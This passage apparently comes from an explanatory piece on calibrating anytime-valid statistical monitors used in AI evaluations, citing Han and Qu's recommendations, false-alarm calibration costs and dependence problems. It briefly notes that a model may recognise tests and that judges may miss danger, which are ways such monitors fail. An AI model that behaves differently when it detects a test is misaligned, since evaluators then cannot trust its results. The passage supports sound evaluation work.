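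An AI evaluator can do the same with models known to be acceptable, running the complete procedure with the same prompts, judges and stopping rule. Han and Qu recommend running such a control for every anytime-valid monitor, for as long as the monitor would run in real use, and counting its alarms on clean data. They also recommend checking directly for dependence, although their own check was inconclusive because changes in the size of the errors, as well as correlation, can affect its result.

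To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm probability is below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 calibration runs with no alarms. At 176 trials each, that is about 10,400 trials, or $104,000 at $10 a trial. The runs also have to be independent, and they are not if they all use the same set of prompts or test slight variants of one model.

Calibrating the threshold on acceptable models controls only false alarms. Raising the upper boundary doesn't help when the model recognises tests or the judge can't detect the danger. To check for those problems, the evaluator needs models known to be dangerous. Calibration may also show that no usable threshold exists, as in Han and Qu's system, where a boundary of 100,000 still produced an alarm in every run. The evaluator then has to remove the dependence, for example by scoring each conversation once or by not retraining the model during the test.
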